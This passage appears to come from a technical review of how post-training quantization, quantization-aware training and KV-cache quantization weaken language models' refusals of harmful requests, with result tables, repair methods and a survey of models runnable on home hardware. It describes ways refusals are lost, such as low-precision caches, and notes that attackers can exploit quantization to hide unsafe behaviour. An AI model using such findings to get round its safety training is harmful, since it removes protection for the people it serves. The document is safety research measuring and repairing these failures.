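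### Conflicting findings in 2024 and 2025

Early studies of post-training quantization (PTQ) disagreed about whether it harms safety. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarizes two from 2024. Kumar and colleagues found that heavy quantization could make models easier to jailbreak, while moderate quantization sometimes made them more resistant. Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models were more resistant than the originals to jailbreaks developed on other models, but more vulnerable to direct attacks. Some of these gains in resistance could arise because a jailbreak tuned to one set of weights may fail on slightly different ones, even if the model has become less likely to refuse.

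*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantization methods on 1,067 questions that a model was likely to decline. AWQ and QUIK round weights to an evenly spaced grid, though QUIK leaves some important weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM replace small groups of weights with entries from a table of typical groups. The figures are the share of replies that a judge model rated safe.

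| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral, so a method's safety on one model does not reliably predict its safety on another.

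Five linguists also read the replies of several Llama versions. They rated 7.4 percent of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 13.5 percent for the 2-bit QuIP# version. The share of garbled replies rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent.

Kharinaev and colleagues also found that a multiple-choice safety test could miss the loss of a model's tendency to refuse, since a model can pick the safe answer on a test and still help with a harmful request. They included a version of Llama that had been modified to remove this tendency. The linguists rated 37 percent of its replies unsafe, yet it scored 73.9 percent on the multiple-choice test, exactly the same as the original.

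### Whether QAT is worse than PTQ

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared quantization methods that involve extra training. AQLM is a PTQ method that can include some fine-tuning. LLM-QAT trains all of a model's weights with simulated rounding, while QLoRA trains small matrices attached to a quantized model. Chen and colleagues ran each method with three sets of ten examples. The first set came from ordinary conversations, the second paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the third paired harmless-looking instructions with replies that encouraged the model to obey anything.

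The 16-bit Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests. The 4-bit versions complied far more often:

| Method | Ordinary examples | "Obey anything" examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Al Hakim and colleagues cite this study as evidence that quantization-aware training (QAT) harms safety more than PTQ. Chen and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude the opposite, provided the training data are harmless. The study's figures don't clearly support either claim. With ordinary examples, AWQ reached 17.4 percent, so two PTQ methods and one QAT method were within two points of each other, and only QLoRA stood out.

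Chen and colleagues also report a much higher figure for AWQ, 42.4 percent, but they obtained it by changing how the model samples its words. Under those settings, the 16-bit original already complied with 25.1 percent of requests, so the rise was about 17 percentage points.

A revised version of Kharinaev and colleagues' study, which covers 66 quantized variants, better supports the claim that QAT is worse. In that version, two QAT techniques, one of them QLoRA, were less safe than the PTQ methods.

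The extra training may reduce safety more than the rounding does. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, harmful compliance at 8 bits rose to 15.1 percent with LLM-QAT and to 41.7 percent with QLoRA, almost as high as at 4 bits. Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But AWQ reached 10.5 percent at 8 bits without any fine-tuning, which is hard to explain and may reflect something else in the test setup.

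These results provide little evidence about the official QAT releases. Google trained the quantized Gemma models to match the output probabilities of the unquantized versions, which should preserve refusals if the training text includes harmful requests. Meta called one of its recipes QLoRA, but that recipe repeated Llama's original post-training instead of using a small public dataset.

### How sample text can affect refusals

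PTQ can depend on data too, because methods such as GPTQ use sample text to determine which errors matter. In the earlier GPTQ example, the weights 1.4 and 2.3 became 1 and 3, instead of the 1 and 2 that plain rounding would have given, because their inputs usually rose and fell together in the sample.

| Inputs | Correct output | Output with GPTQ | Output with plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (typical of the sample) | 3.7 | 4 | 3 |
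| 1 and −1 (rare in the sample) | −0.9 | −2 | −1 |

GPTQ is more accurate on the typical input but much less accurate on the rare one. If harmful requests produce patterns that are rare in the sample text, GPTQ could reduce the average error while increasing the error that affects refusals.

Al Hakim and colleagues' tests in three languages fit this explanation, since developers usually calibrate these methods on English text. For harmful requests, the table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated safe. All the quantized versions are 4-bit.

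| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |

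Quantization hardly changed Gemma's and Qwen's results in English, but it lowered all three models' results in Korean and Arabic. Refusals in those languages may also have been less secure before quantization, because most safety training is in English. Some of the drop may come from incoherent replies, which the judge counted as neither safe nor unsafe. GPTQ seems to have damaged Llama more generally, as the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 76.5 to 34.7 percent.

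Two 8-bit methods that compute scales while the model runs stayed within four points of the original in every language.

### Refusals and text quality in 51 combinations

Kadadekar tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in up to nine versions each. The 51 versions comprise six baselines, 34 quantized GGUF files and 11 files made with AWQ or GPTQ. Nine versions kept their text quality, but their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The quality figures below use BERTScore, which measures how closely a text resembles a reference text in meaning.

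| Model | Version | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

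In a tenth file, the 2-bit GGUF version of Mistral 7B, quality fell by 2.1 points, just over the limit of two, and refusals fell by 11.4 points. Kadadekar also applied a stricter check that rejected files for other safety failures, including files whose quality and refusals had both collapsed. The last column gives the largest rise or fall in refusals, as measured by a judge model.

| Format | Files | Stable quality, fewer refusals | Rejected | Largest change in refusals |
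|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 points |

None of the 16 GGUF files at 5 bits or more failed, but seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files refused less often with no loss of quality. By elimination, Qwen2.5 7B was the only model whose AWQ and GPTQ versions both passed. Al Hakim and colleagues likewise found almost no change in that model's English refusals.

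The two tables use slightly different measures. The figures in the first probably come from a search for stock refusal phrases, because the judge measured smaller changes. The phrase search gives a loss of 13.6 points for one of the 3-bit GGUF files, but the judge's largest change for any of them was 8.2 points, so that file would not have reached the ten-point threshold by the judge's measure. A phrase search can count a refusal in unfamiliar words as compliance, and Kadadekar found that the damaged models did vary their wording more. But this can't fully explain the largest losses, since the judge also recorded changes of more than 50 points.

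Another weakness of the comparison between formats is that Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ files in other programs, which may have presented the prompts differently. Llama 3.2 1B's text apparently improved by eight points, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause, so something else may have changed as well. The results are a good reason to test AWQ and GPTQ files, but they don't prove that these methods are much more dangerous than GGUF at the same precision.

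The relationship between quality and safety also varied by model. For every pair of quality and safety measures, the two rose and fell together across the versions of some models but moved in opposite directions for others. A developer who found that better text went with safer replies in one model could therefore be wrong to expect the same of another.

Testing refusals directly takes little compute for models of this size. Generating replies to all the safety prompts took about 35 GPU hours for the 51 combinations, or roughly 40 minutes each.

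### Qwen3 and sampling error

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B at several precisions. They used 300 prompts for each of four measures: compliance with requests to deceive, compliance with harmful requests, success on everyday requests from real users, and ability to follow precise instructions.

| Version | Deceptive compliance | Harmful compliance | Everyday requests | Precise instructions |
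|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 42.7% | 14.7% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| INT8 | 47.0% | 13.3% | 62.7% | 80.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 45.3% | 11.0% | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| INT4 | 53.7% | 19.0% | 57.7% | 82.3% |

At INT4, deceptive compliance rose by 11.0 points and harmful compliance by 4.3 points. To check whether chance could explain these differences, one can calculate the standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts:

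SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The standard error of the difference for deception is √(0.427 × 0.573/300 + 0.537 × 0.463/300), or about 4.1 points. If there were no real change, 95 percent of differences would be smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or 7.9 points, so the 11-point rise exceeds ordinary sampling error. The 4.3-point rise for harmful requests is within ordinary sampling error, since the limit there is 6.0 points.

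This calculation treats the two sets of replies as independent, although both versions received the same prompts. Harmful compliance rose by 13 replies, from 44 to 57. That rise would be significant in a paired test if the two versions differed on no more than 43 prompts in total, but the number can't be worked out from the percentages. The deception result also calls for caution, because the table contains 12 comparisons with BF16 and the chance that at least one would look this striking without any real effect is about 8 percent.

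Harmful compliance also rose in a second test, which used 426 prompts from the same collection and a different judge model. The rate was 35.9 percent in BF16 and 44.1 percent at INT4, a difference of 8.2 points, which exceeds the sampling limit of 6.6. The change of judge probably accounts for much of the gap between the BF16 model's two rates, 14.7 and 35.9 percent. That gap is far larger than the effect of quantization.

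Incoherent text accounts for most of the larger rise in harmful compliance that Agnihotri and colleagues saw in Qwen3-1.7B, from 56.7 to 77.6 percent. They labelled a reply incoherent if more than 30 percent of its three-word sequences were repeats. By that measure, 3.1 percent of the BF16 replies and 42.0 percent of the INT4 replies were incoherent. When a user asked for an insult, for example, the INT4 model repeated itself about "insinuating". A judge can count such a reply as compliance because it doesn't decline the request.

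Only 58.0 percent of the INT4 replies were coherent, so at most that share were both coherent and compliant. In BF16, at least 56.7 − 3.1 = 53.6 percent were both. Coherent harmful replies therefore increased by at most 4.4 points, although the headline rate rose by 20.9. The INT4 model had also lost much of its general ability, solving 9 percent of a set of programming tasks compared with 41 percent before.

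Al Hakim and colleagues found an extreme case of the same problem. The 8-bit method SmoothQuant made Gemma 7B produce only irrelevant or invalid text, and two automatic classifiers labelled all its replies harmful. The researchers excluded that version from further analysis.

Agnihotri and colleagues also add to earlier evidence that attackers can exploit quantization to make a model that seems safe at full precision misbehave at low precision.

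### Few tests of large models and official files

Kadadekar, Chen and colleagues, Al Hakim and colleagues, and Agnihotri and colleagues all tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none reports testing a developer's own quantized files. Kadadekar, for instance, made the AWQ and GPTQ files with public tools. Their results therefore can't show whether Google's QAT models or Meta's phone models refuse as reliably as the originals. OpenAI tested the official 4-bit gpt-oss files, but there is no 16-bit version to compare them with.

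Some earlier studies included larger models. Kharinaev and colleagues' overview of that work lists safety tests of a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and tests of Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B. The tests of the two largest models used multiple-choice questions on topics such as truthfulness and social bias, so they didn't measure refusals.

Larger models usually lose less quality when quantized. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues also found larger models to behave more consistently across quantization methods. Flagship models may therefore keep more of their refusal behavior, but Kadadekar's results suggest that retained quality alone is not enough evidence of this.

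### Quantizing the context cache

A user can also weaken a model's refusals without changing the model file, by quantizing the KV cache. Many programs can store this cache of intermediate results at lower precision to make room for longer conversations. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the weights at 16 bits. It measured the share of harmful requests that a model refused with a full-precision cache but fulfilled with a quantized one. This measure excludes requests that the model fulfilled at full precision but refused after quantization, so it can only show losses.

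The share of refusals lost varied widely between models. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B lost 90.3 percent, Mistral 7B 15.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 0.8 percent. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8 percent at 3 bits but 91.8 percent at 2 bits. Large models could also lose most of their refusals, as Qwen2.5 72B did at 2 bits (98.4 percent).

Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3 percent, so its loss would be easy to miss. Qwen's perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.5 to 16.8 percent. The model had plainly broken down in general, so many of its apparent failures to refuse may have been garbled text.

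At 2 bits, Yi 1.5 9B became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. It fulfilled 54.9 percent of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 2.0 to 85.2 percent.

Even a common 8-bit setting can reduce a model's refusals. In the serving program vLLM, Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3 percent of its refusals with one FP8 format, 7.1 percent with another, and 0.2 percent with evenly spaced 8-bit values. The first FP8 format uses five of its eight bits for the exponent and only two for the fraction, so it covers a wide range of values but rounds each one coarsely.

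### Why refusals might be fragile

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to uneven ranges in the cached data. Each cached entry has many channels, and a few have far larger ranges than the others. Suppose the widest channel has a range of 16 and the channels that matter for refusals have a range of 1. If all of them share one 4-bit scale, its 15 steps are each 16 ÷ 15 ≈ 1.07 wide, so the refusal channels round to only one or two different values. If each channel has its own scale, the refusal channels' steps are only about 0.067 wide.

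Separate scales don't help when refusals depend on the widest channels, because these determine the shared scale anyway. To find out which case applies, Xu and colleagues identify the layer whose quantization costs the most refusals and calculate

PCR = 1 − (loss with separate scales ÷ loss with a shared scale)

PCR stands for per-channel reduction. A value near 1 means that finer scales prevent most of the loss. Gemma 2 9B scored 100 percent and Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.5 percent. Combined with the number of sensitive layers, PCR guided the choice of repair for the nine main models:

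| Model | Cache | Refusals lost | After repair | Repair | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit | 15.2% | 7.3% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4-bit | 10.2% | 4.2% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit | 0.8% | 0.2% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3-bit | 51.6% | 7.6% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |
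| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | 43.8% | 6.9% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 3-bit | 19.9% | 5.4% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2-bit | 91.8% | 2.7% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2-bit | 46.2% | 2.5% | One scale per 64 channels | 3% |

The repair reduced losses in all nine models, but in another test smaller groups increased Llama 3.1's losses by 46 percent. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and requires sending the model harmful requests.

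Xu and colleagues also suggest why the damage may not show up in perplexity. Refusal may depend on a few directions in the model's internal activity that carry little of the total signal. If these directions carry a hundredth of the average energy, their ratio of signal to rounding noise is a hundred times worse than average. Perplexity reflects the whole signal, so it would barely change.

This explanation is less well established for quantized weights. Kadadekar examined 17 full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions for internal signs that could identify the dangerous ones:

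- Uncertainty about the first token of a reply changed by similar amounts in dangerous and harmless versions.
- The refusal direction had a similarity to the original's of more than 0.97 in every quantized version, on a scale where 1 means identical.
- Changes in the model's confidence were unrelated to the risk.
- Neurons that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts suffered 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true of versions that still refused.

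The last result could help explain why quantization endangers refusals at all, but it doesn't identify the files that will fail.

The wording of refusals was a better warning sign. Kadadekar combined four features into an index: the share of refusals using the most common opening, the number of different openings, how evenly the model uses them, and the length of the refusals. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the share using the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and refusals became 68 tokens longer on average.

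The index flagged 22 of the 45 quantized files, including all nine that lost refusals without losing quality and the one near miss. But Kadadekar chose the index's features and thresholds using the same 45 files, so it may do worse on others. Calculating the index also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies could check directly whether they are refusals.

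### Repairs that include safety in quantization

Ordinary quantization methods try to preserve a model's outputs on general text. A developer can instead include refusals in the objective, or restore them afterwards. Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, does the latter in three steps:

1. The original and quantized models answer the same prompts. The original's answer counts as the better one.
2. A score estimates how much each weight affects these answers, by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss. The method selects the top 60 percent.
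3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the selected weights to favor the original's answers, while keeping them in the low-precision format.

For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺|x) ÷ p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) ÷ p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here p₀ is the probability the quantized model gives an answer before the repair, p is the probability it gives that answer during training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. No one has to label the answers, but the method assumes that the original model always gives the better one.

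On the 4-bit Llama 2, Q-resafe reduced harmful compliance after QLoRA from 42.3 to 2.4 percent, close to the original model's 0.3 percent. Ordinary DPO also reached 2.4 percent, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. Selecting safety-critical weights, which Chen and colleagues credit for the improvement, mainly saves time, since training all the weights gave a slightly lower rate (1.6 percent) than training 60 percent of them (1.8 percent). Training only 20 percent of the weights left harmful compliance at 13.9 percent.

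Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping the most important weights at 16 bits. They score each weight by how strongly changing it would affect the model's responses to harmful requests, minus the effect on ordinary responses. They add a similar score for social bias, then leave the 60 percent of weights with the highest totals unchanged and quantize the rest with AWQ.

Keeping many weights at 16 bits greatly reduces the benefit of quantization. If 60 percent of the weights have 16 bits and 40 percent have 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits, so the file would be larger than an ordinary 8-bit one. Keeping 20 percent at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4. With that setting, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6.7 percent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 9.0 percent for plain AWQ and 9.7 percent for the original model.

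With 60 percent of its weights protected from rounding, the same model gave safe replies to 66.1 percent of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 15.2 percent for the original. Protecting weights should at best preserve the original's behavior, so the improvement must come from rounding the other 40 percent. The model may have become more cautious in general. Testing it on harmless Korean requests could show whether it did.

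Other methods address safety during quantization itself. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a contrastive term to the quantization objective to pull the model toward desired behavior and away from undesired behavior. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore a model's safety training.

A developer could also make refusals sturdier before releasing the weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that two models can refuse equally well but differ in how much they tolerate small changes to their weights. If moving a weight by 0.03 raises the loss on safety examples by 0.001 in one model and by 0.1 in the other, rounding will probably harm the second model more.

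After ordinary safety training, their method therefore adds a small random change v, scaled by β, to the weights θ of the most sensitive layers. It measures the safety loss f, does the same with the opposite change, and estimates a direction for the next training step:

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] ÷ 2β × v

Repeating this with different random changes favors weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. Liu, Wu and colleagues report that a few such steps made safety training more robust to disturbances. If that holds for flagship models, a developer could apply the method once to the 16-bit weights, and community conversions made from them would benefit too.

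## January 2025 to December 2026: what a home computer could run

In January 2025, the strongest official variant that fit on a 24 GB gaming card was a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It answered 62 percent of the science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. By late 2026, similar cards could run models that scored above 80 percent on the same test, and a desktop Mac could run a model with 224 billion parameters. Official variants account for part of this progress, and the rest came from better small models, community conversions and software that can run a model too large for the graphics card's memory.

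### What fits on which machine

The table gives the memory for the weights alone. DeepSeek published its distilled models at 16 bits, so people who wanted them at 4 bits used community conversions. Most scores came from the models' developers, but Gemma 3's came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Kimi K3's came from NVIDIA. *腾讯混元开源 Hy4 flash GGUF 量化权重及配套推理代码* (吴, 2026) reports Tencent's results for its Hy4 flash model, and Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* gives the figures for Alibaba's newest small model.

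| Machine | Date | Model | Low-precision file | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Jan 2025 | 1.5B R1 student | Community, 4-bit | 1 GB | GPQA 33.8% |
| Phone | June 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B | Official, mobile format | 1.1 GB | None published |
| 16 GB laptop | Jan 2025 | 8B R1 student | Community, 4-bit | 4.5 GB | GPQA 49.0% |
| 16 GB laptop | May 2025 | 8B student of R1-0528 | Community, 4-bit | 4.6 GB | GPQA 61.1% |
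| 16 GB laptop | Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Official, MXFP4 | 13.8 GB | GPQA 71.5% |
| 24 GB card | Jan 2025 | 32B R1 student | Community, 4-bit | 18 GB | GPQA 62.1% |
| 24 GB card | Apr 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | Official, QAT | 15.3 GB | GPQA 43% |
| 24 GB card | Dec 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Community, 4-bit | From 20.5 GB | DeepSWE 61.8 |
| Workstation | Jan 2025 | 70B R1 student | Community, 4-bit | 40 GB | GPQA 65.2% |
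| Workstation | Nov 2026 | Hy4 flash | Official, Q3_K | 155 GB, partly on disk | DeepSWE 64.3 |
| Server | Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Official, FP8 | 671 GB | GPQA 71.5% |
| Server | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Official, MXFP4 | 1,560 GB | GPQA 93.2% |

DeepSWE v1.1 tests software engineering, so its scores can't be compared with GPQA scores. The scores for Gemma 3 and the models distilled from R1 are for the 16-bit versions, and the 4-bit versions probably score slightly lower. Some models leave little memory free, especially gpt-oss-20b on a 16 GB laptop.

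DeepSeek's distilled 32B model was still too large for a gaming card, since its 16-bit files take up 64 GB. Volunteers then quantized it to reduce the file size. OpenAI and Google quantized gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 themselves.

### Full R1 compared with its 32B student

At 4.5 bits per weight, R1 takes up 377 GB and the 32B student 18 GB. Epoch AI priced NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at under $2,500 in 2025. One such card holds the student with room for a long context. R1 would need about twelve, which would cost up to $30,000 for the cards alone.

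Distillation mainly reduced the amount of memory needed. At the same memory bandwidth, the student is not much faster than R1. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters per token, so at 4.5 bits per parameter it reads about 21 GB of weights each time. The student uses all of its weights and reads 18 GB. With memory that delivers 1,000 GB per second, about what an RTX 4090 has, R1 could generate at most 48 tokens per second and the student 55.

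The student scored 7 points lower than R1 on AIME 2024 and 9 points lower on GPQA. It probably lost more in factual knowledge, which DeepSeek's published scores for the students barely cover. In DeepSeek's later V4 family, the smaller model also falls furthest behind the larger one in factual recall.

### An 8B student in a medical exam

The closest thing to a direct test of this loss comes from a hospital in China. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They used R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high over the internet, and ran a 4-bit conversion of DeepSeek's 8B Llama student on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card. They chose the laptop to represent what a small clinic might own.

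| Model | Correct answers | Median time | 95% of replies took less than | Failed first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, cloud | 89.5% | 26.5 s | 111.5 s | 4.6% |
| o3-mini-high, cloud | 78.2% | 10.1 s | 26.8 s | 2.3% |
| 8B student, laptop | 55.0% | 16.2 s | 50.9 s | 0.2% |

Guessing would give 25 percent, so the student model did better than chance but still got almost half the medical questions wrong. It was more reliable than R1, however. He et al. counted a first attempt as failed if the connection broke, the answer was invalid or the reply took more than two minutes. That happened 46 times with R1 and twice with the student model.

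Rounding to 4 bits probably explains little of the 34.5-point gap, since it barely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on medical exam questions in an earlier study. The student may have lost some points because of poor formatting. It often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed, and the researchers marked a reply wrong if it contained no clear choice. They did not test the 16-bit student or an ordinary Llama model of the same size, tests that would have separated the effects of rounding, size and DeepSeek's training.

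He and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge by using a search program to add the seven most relevant passages from 18 medical textbooks to each question. The student's score rose only to 56.8 percent, a gain that could be due to chance, and its median time rose to 22.6 seconds. R1's score fell to 85.6 percent. A better search program might have helped more, since this one did not re-rank the passages it found. The questions came from exams, so the results don't show how well any of the models would diagnose real patients.

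### Models listed as "DeepSeek-R1"

He et al. call the student "DeepSeek-R1:8b", its name in the library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. DeepSeek's own name for it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, makes clear that it is a Llama model trained on text related to R1's, whereas the short name suggests a small edition of R1 itself.

The name "DeepSeek-R1" doesn't identify a single model. Since May 2025, DeepSeek has had two official distilled models with 8 billion parameters, one built on Llama and one on Qwen3, and the Qwen3 model is far better at mathematics. Someone who installs "DeepSeek-R1" on a laptop and finds that it gets medical facts wrong has learned little about the 671-billion-parameter model. A distilled model's safety is also a poor guide to the full model's. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, R1 handled plainly worded harmful requests much more safely than the 8B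 Llama model did.

### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

Epoch AI estimated that the best models for a single gaming card matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For each of four measures, it fitted one line through the top scores of frontier models over time and another through those of models that fit on a card, then calculated the average distance between them in months:

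| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, user votes between pairs of replies | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 percent in July 2025.

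The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models to well-known tests, and the lag was longest on LM Arena, which has no fixed questions to prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for small models, the lag on a gaming card would be one to two years.

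The memory assumptions also affect which models count. Epoch AI allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, 6.6 GiB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software. By this calculation, a 24 GB card can hold about 27 billion parameters. Epoch AI treated the card's 24 GB as 22.4 GiB, but an RTX 4090 has 24 GiB, enough for about 3 billion more. But reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI notes that 20,000 tokens would need about 15 GiB for the cache, though some newer designs, such as Gemma 4 31B, use much less.

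This estimate dates from August 2025. The later estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover open models of any size, most of which are far too large for a gaming card. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Strong open parents seem to have kept appearing quickly, but these figures don't measure the current lag on a home computer.

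### How much the variants contributed

Scores from early 2025 give a rough estimate of how much distillation and quantization each added. A 24 GB card can hold a model with about 8 billion parameters at 16 bits or one with about 32 billion at 4 bits. The table gives GPQA Diamond scores for an ordinary model and an R1 student of each size. The ordinary models' scores come from Epoch AI.

| What the card holds | Ordinary model | R1 student |
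|---|---|---|
| 8B model at 16 bits | 26% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 49% |
| 32B model at 4 bits | 47% (Qwen2.5 32B) | 62% |

Distillation added 23 points at the smaller size and 15 at the larger. Switching to a larger model in a 4-bit file added 21 points without distillation and 13 with it. Together, the two added 36 points, and each contributed about half. This split slightly overstates quantization's contribution because the 32B scores come from 16-bit tests. It also relies on comparing models from different families. The 4-bit files for the models distilled from R1 came from the community.

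Newer small models then raised scores further. On the same test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 66.8 percent in April 2025 and its Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 71 percent in July. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 2026, scored 84.5 percent in tests by the software company Red Hat that FriendliAI reproduces. That is 22 points above DeepSeek's 32B student, a larger gain than distillation had produced at that size. *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4*, a community conversion, reduces the model from 67 to 21.9 GB.

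But distillation also played some part in these models. Alibaba distilled the original Qwen3-30B-A3B from larger Qwen3 models, and Epoch AI names distillation as one reason for the short lag. Benchmark scores can't show how much of the later progress came from better teachers and how much from better base models.

Mixture-of-experts designs mainly contributed speed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, a tenth of what a 32-billion-parameter model without experts uses, and the conversion's publisher reports 168 tokens per second on one GPU. But Epoch AI points out that such models do worse than conventional ones with the same total number of parameters. When the whole model has to fit in the GPU's memory, the extra speed therefore comes with lower quality.

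### Moving part of the model out of graphics memory

*Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) introduced Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters, although the model's name gives only 35 billion. Most of the rest form a lookup table called Engram, which returns stored information about the last few tokens. The model reads only a few rows for each token, so the table can stay on a solid-state drive (SSD). At 8 bits, Unsloth's version is a 62.3 GB download but needs only 40.5 GB of memory for its weights. At 4 bits it needs 20.5 to 24.7 GB, and at 3 bits 17 to 19 GB.

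智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model scored 25 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest for any model under 150 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B, the previous model of similar size, scored 20. (The index now uses harder tests than in 2025, when DeepSeek's 32B student scored 41.)

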